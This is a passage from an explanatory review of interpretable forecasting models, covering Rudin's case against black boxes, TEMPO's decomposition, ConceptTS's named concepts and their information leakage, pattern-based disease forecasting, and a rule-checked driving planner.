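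Even a correct name isn't enough for the nurse to decide what to do, because high lactate, like many of the diagnoses in Delphi-2M's forecasts, may be a sign of the danger rather than its cause. A doctor may also have ordered the lactate test only because they already suspected a serious infection. In that case, the forecast partly reflects the doctor's suspicion and shouldn't count as independent confirmation of it.

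## Forecasting models built to be explained

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to look for explanations inside models that were not designed to be explained. Developers could instead design forecasters that people can understand from the start. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that they should do this whenever the stakes are high, and that the resulting models would usually be almost as accurate as black boxes.

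Like Babic and colleagues, Rudin objects to explaining a black box after the fact with a simpler model that imitates it. A perfect imitation could replace the black box, so if people still need the black box, the imitation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it misdescribes the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. It can also rely on the wrong inputs, as with the bookmakers' odds in the rate-cut example. An imitation could use race to match arrest predictions that depend only on age and criminal record, because both are correlated with race. Her objection barely applies to direct tests, such as removing a news article and running the model again.

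Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, mainly for tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as loan applications. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules did about as well. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Using fewer entries also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If 1% of entries are wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error.

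Rudin accepts that readable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that some task might require a black box, although she hadn't come across such a task. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are.

### How much accuracy readable forecasters lose

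A single reading in a time series means much less than a column in a loan application, so forecasting is a harder test of Rudin's premise. Prophet is a widely used tool that forecasts by adding up components such as a trend and seasonal patterns. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026) reports that Prophet's error on financial data was 0.0980, about 30% higher than the 0.0751 of a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. On retail data, Prophet did better than the random forest.

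Newer designs use neural networks and make only part of the calculation readable. *PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) divides a series into patches and builds the forecast from each patch's contribution. Tomioka and Yoshimura report accuracy comparable to recent forecasting methods. An operator could see how much yesterday evening's demand added to tomorrow's forecast, but not why the network gave it that weight.

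A full test would also include time-series foundation models, which, as *t₀* (2026) points out, don't need refitting for every dataset. A company with thousands of different series might accept a black box to avoid building a readable model for each one, even if the readable models were equally accurate.

### TEMPO: a forecast in three parts

In *TEMPO*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2023) split a series into a trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and a remainder before GPT-2 processes it. They doubted that GPT-2 could separate these parts itself. If attention works like principal component analysis, as Zhou and colleagues argued, it can't fully separate a trend from an overlapping seasonal pattern.

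GPT-2 receives the three parts one after another in a single sequence. Separate output layers turn the results into three forecasts, and the model adds them up. Here is an invented example for electricity demand, in megawatts:

| Hour | Trend | Season | Remainder | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. | 800 | −180 | 5 | 625 |
| 6 p.m. | 810 | 150 | −10 | 950 |

An operator can see that the seasonal part adds 150 megawatts at 6 p.m., but not why it adds 150 rather than 120, because that calculation happens inside GPT-2. The trend, seasonal and remainder forecasts may also not be independent. GPT-2 lets each position in a sequence use information from all earlier positions, so the seasonal forecast can depend on the trend, and the remainder's forecast can depend on both.

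Cao and colleagues then fitted a separate model, a generalised additive model, to GPT-2's output. It has a constant, a term for each part and terms for combinations of parts. For 6 p.m., it might give

780 (constant) + 25 (trend) + 120 (season) − 5 (remainder) + 20 (trend and season together) = 940

The combined term could mean that evening peaks are higher when overall demand is high. The total is 10 megawatts below the real forecast because the additive model only approximates the forecaster. Ye and colleagues are referring to this additive model when they call TEMPO's method after-the-fact. The sum in the table is built into the forecaster and produces the forecast, so Rudin's objection to imitations applies only to the additive model.

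Ye and colleagues also class the method as a local explanation, but the Shapley analysis that Cao and colleagues published is global because it uses the average error on a whole dataset when one or more parts are missing. For readings from an electrical transformer, the published errors imply that the seasonal part accounts for 51% of the improvement in accuracy over having no parts, and the trend and the remainder for about 24% each. Those shares don't explain why the model forecast a high value on a particular day.

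In versions of TEMPO without its written prompts, the split cut the average squared error by 12% on the transformer data and 4% on electricity use. It also makes the model's structure more readable, though most of the calculation remains hidden.

### Forecasting disease from common patterns

*Sequential pattern transformer (SPT)* (Assadi Shalmani, Khani and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer on common sequences of diagnoses, which people can read, instead of on full patient histories. The sequences come from the hospital records of 258,460 people with type 2 diabetes in Maryland. For example, "high blood pressure, then kidney disease, then heart failure" would count as a pattern if at least 1,000 patients had those diagnoses in that order. The records contained 95,630 such patterns.

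A doctor can read each pattern and check how many patients it fits. But an ordinary transformer makes the forecasts, and it doesn't show which patterns led to each one. The researchers explain individual forecasts with SHAP, as Shmatko and colleagues did for Delphi-2M. In one case, the model forecast that a patient would next need rehabilitation, and SHAP attributed that forecast almost entirely to chronic kidney disease.

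The model's top five predictions included the correct next diagnosis 86% of the time, compared with 71% for an LSTM, an older type of neural network for sequences. But the test was probably too easy. The training, validation and test sets add up to exactly 95,630, the number of patterns, so the researchers seem to have tested the model on patterns rather than patients. Any part of a common pattern is at least as common as the whole, so if A, B, C, D is in the test set, A, B, D may well be in the training set.

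The researchers also adapted the model to a second hospital database. They report that it ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60.61% of cases, in the top three in 90.91% and in the top five in 96.97%. These percentages match 20, 30 and 32 correct out of 33, so the test may have included only 33 cases.

Assadi Shalmani and colleagues didn't train the same transformer on full histories, so their results can't show whether using patterns helps or harms accuracy. Using patterns does narrow what the model can forecast, because the model receives only sequences shared by at least 1,000 patients. The researchers say it isn't intended for rare diseases.

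### Forecasting through named concepts

Jiang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *ConceptTS*, make the forecast pass through concepts with names, such as "cold" or "calm". They forecast PM2.5, the finest particles in polluted air, at three monitoring stations in Beijing. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads a statistical summary of the data, proposes concepts and writes a short program for each one that labels every stretch of training data as fitting the concept or not.
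2. The researchers drop concepts that are almost always or almost never true.
3. A neural network learns to give each concept an activation, p, between 0 and 1.
4. A second network, the decoder, turns the activations into a forecast.

The decoder receives each concept as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent":

c = p · e⁺ + (1 − p) · e⁻

If e⁺ is (2, 0), e⁻ is (0, 1) and p is 0.75, then c is (1.5, 0.25). The two vectors are the same for every input, so the input can affect c only through p.

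A user can change one activation and see how the forecast changes. In two examples, Jiang and colleagues raised "calm" from 0 to 1, and the predicted pollution rose, as it should, since still air doesn't disperse particles. But users still can't see how the decoder combines the concepts. There may also be too many concepts to take in. Rudin's rule of thumb is that people can handle about seven things at once, and one version has 790 activations per forecast, with 47 concepts for each of 16 parts of the forecast period and 38 more for the past and the period as a whole.

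At the main test station, ConceptTS had an average error of 12.71 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with 12.34 for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. But both models received the weather and the levels of other pollutants for the hours they were forecasting, including PM10, which covers PM2.5 as well as larger particles. Without any future values, ConceptTS's error rose to 55.59, compared with 54.78 for the best black box.

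The results for DLinear, one of the competitors, give some support to Rudin's argument. DLinear forecasts each hour as a fixed weighted sum of past readings, and its error was 56.27, less than 3% above the best. At another station, it handled large errors better than ConceptTS did. An economist could inspect its weights much like those of a vector autoregression, without a language model to name anything. Jiang and colleagues didn't include a foundation model in either comparison.

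### When information leaks past a concept

Named concepts explain a forecast only if the information in each one matches its name. Otherwise, a user may read "cold" when the model is using something else. Information that the names don't describe can still affect the forecast, either by bypassing the concepts or by being encoded in their activations.

ConceptTS is designed with a narrow channel that bypasses its concepts and carries extra information straight to the decoder. A penalty during training limits how much the model uses this channel. To see how much it still relied on the channel, Jiang and colleagues compared the full model's error with its error using concepts alone.

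| Penalty on the extra channel | Error, full model | Error, concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

The version with the lowest error nearly matches XGBoost, but it depends heavily on the channel that nobody can read. With the strongest penalty, the predictions come almost entirely from the concepts, but the error is 24% higher than XGBoost's. That gap is a fairer estimate of how much accuracy the model loses by being readable than the 3% gap in the main comparison.

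Even with the channel closed, the activations can still carry extra information. For example, "cold" might be 0.91 on windy winter days and 0.97 on still ones. A user would read both as "cold", but the decoder could use the difference to predict whether the wind will clear the air.

Jiang and colleagues tested what information the activations carry by replacing them with other values. The error was 15.37 with the model's own activations, 60.82 with random ones, and 99.66 with the opposite of the correct labels. The decoder clearly uses the activations, although reversing every label also creates impossible weather, such as a mild day labeled both hot and cold.

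With the correct labels, the error rose to 23.33, although it should not have risen if the activations represented only the concepts they are named after. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the activations record degrees, such as "very cold" or "slightly cold", which a yes-or-no label omits. That is plausible, but a "cold" activation that also tracked the wind would produce the same result. Comparing activations on days that are equally cold but differ in wind would help distinguish the two explanations.

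Some names are poor descriptions from the start. The model had the future temperatures, but when given one forecast period labelled as warming and one that wasn't, it gave the warming period the higher activation only 60% of the time. For "cold", it ranked the two periods correctly almost every time. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weak result for warming to labelling rules based on averages and slopes, which describe levels well but miss the shape of a curve.

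They found a more serious leak in an earlier design. *ProtoTS* (2025) forecasts by comparing the input with a set of typical curves and reports state-of-the-art accuracy. It multiplies each curve by a match score, which the user sees, and by a second number that comes straight from the network. Suppose two curves have values of 100 and 200 at noon, and both have match scores of 0.5:

- Monday: 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 + 0.5 × 1.2 × 200 = 140
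- Tuesday: 0.5 × 1.0 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 200 = 70

ProtoTS's forecast can halve while the scores it displays stay the same. When Jiang and colleagues trained ProtoTS on their own data, the scores for its 12 main curves were nearly equal whatever the input, and the second number carried most of the information. Accuracy fell noticeably when they forced the scores to differ. Their own model, ConceptTS, competes with ProtoTS, so an independent check would be useful.

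ConceptTS's fixed vectors and its penalty on the extra channel are both meant to reduce leakage. Rounding each activation to 0 or 1 during training would reduce it further, because the activation for "cold" could no longer vary by small amounts, but it would probably make the forecasts worse.

In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) limit the input instead. Their forecaster combines a learned repeating pattern with a second part that uses masks to select readings. They report that it matches the error of leading black-box models and needs only 14% to 20% of the readings to forecast accurately. They also found that the explanations built into earlier readable forecasters were a poor guide to how those models produced their forecasts, so a readable structure needs testing as much as any other explanation. Because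 the method selects readings without naming them, it avoids misleading names, but the user has to work out what the selected readings mean.

### A driving planner that has to obey stated facts

Driving models that write their reasons often plan a path that barely depends on them. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, make the link explicit with hand-written rules. An existing planner proposes 32 paths and ranks them. A separate vision-language model writes a list of facts about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and how far the car can go before it has to stop. The rules then reject any path that

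- strays more than half a metre outside the free space
- passes within half a metre of another road user
- enters an oncoming lane
- crosses the stop line at a red light
- goes more than 3 metres past the point where the car should stop

If the stated free distance is 20 metres, for example, the check rejects a 27-metre path and allows a 22-metre one. The car then takes whichever remaining path the planner ranks highest, or the planner's original choice if none remain. A reviewer can see which rule changed the path and which fact triggered that rule. The rules have no information about the scene other than the stated facts, so nothing else about the scene can affect which paths they reject.

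The explanation is therefore faithful, but the fact it states may be wrong. The check changed the path in 1,221 frames of a difficult benchmark, and the simulator confirmed the fact in only 40% of them.

To test whether the facts improved the driving, Jain and colleagues ran a control that switched to the planner's next-best path in the same frames without using the facts. The benchmark's score combines safety with progress and comfort.

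| Facts used | Score | Gain over the planner alone | Gain over the control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | | |
| From the vision-language model | 43.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Exact, from maps and annotations | 45.6 | 4.4 | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |

Exact facts clearly helped, and facts the model produced itself may have helped too, though the result is also consistent with no benefit. Further training made several kinds of fact more accurate, but the gain over the planner alone fell from 2.4 points to 1.2.

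Two learned components that used no stated facts raised the score far more, from 41.2 to 51.8. Adding the free-distance rule to that system raised the score to 52.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a benchmark of more ordinary scenes, the rule lowered the score from 90.2 to 88.2, partly because the car sometimes stopped for a nonexistent red light.

Jain and colleagues also gave the facts to two learned components as ordinary inputs. One component changed its choice in more than a third of frames when the facts were missing, so it was using them, but neither component drove better with them. Nobody could tell which fact had caused a given change.

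The rules explain only the changes they make. They do not explain why the planner proposed its 32 paths and preferred one of them, or why the vision-language model stated a particular fact. After a crash, an investigator could learn why the car had stopped early, but not why it had failed to stop. Before the further training, the model missed about a third of the red lights in real images, and when it misses a light, the rules reject no path that an investigator could examine.
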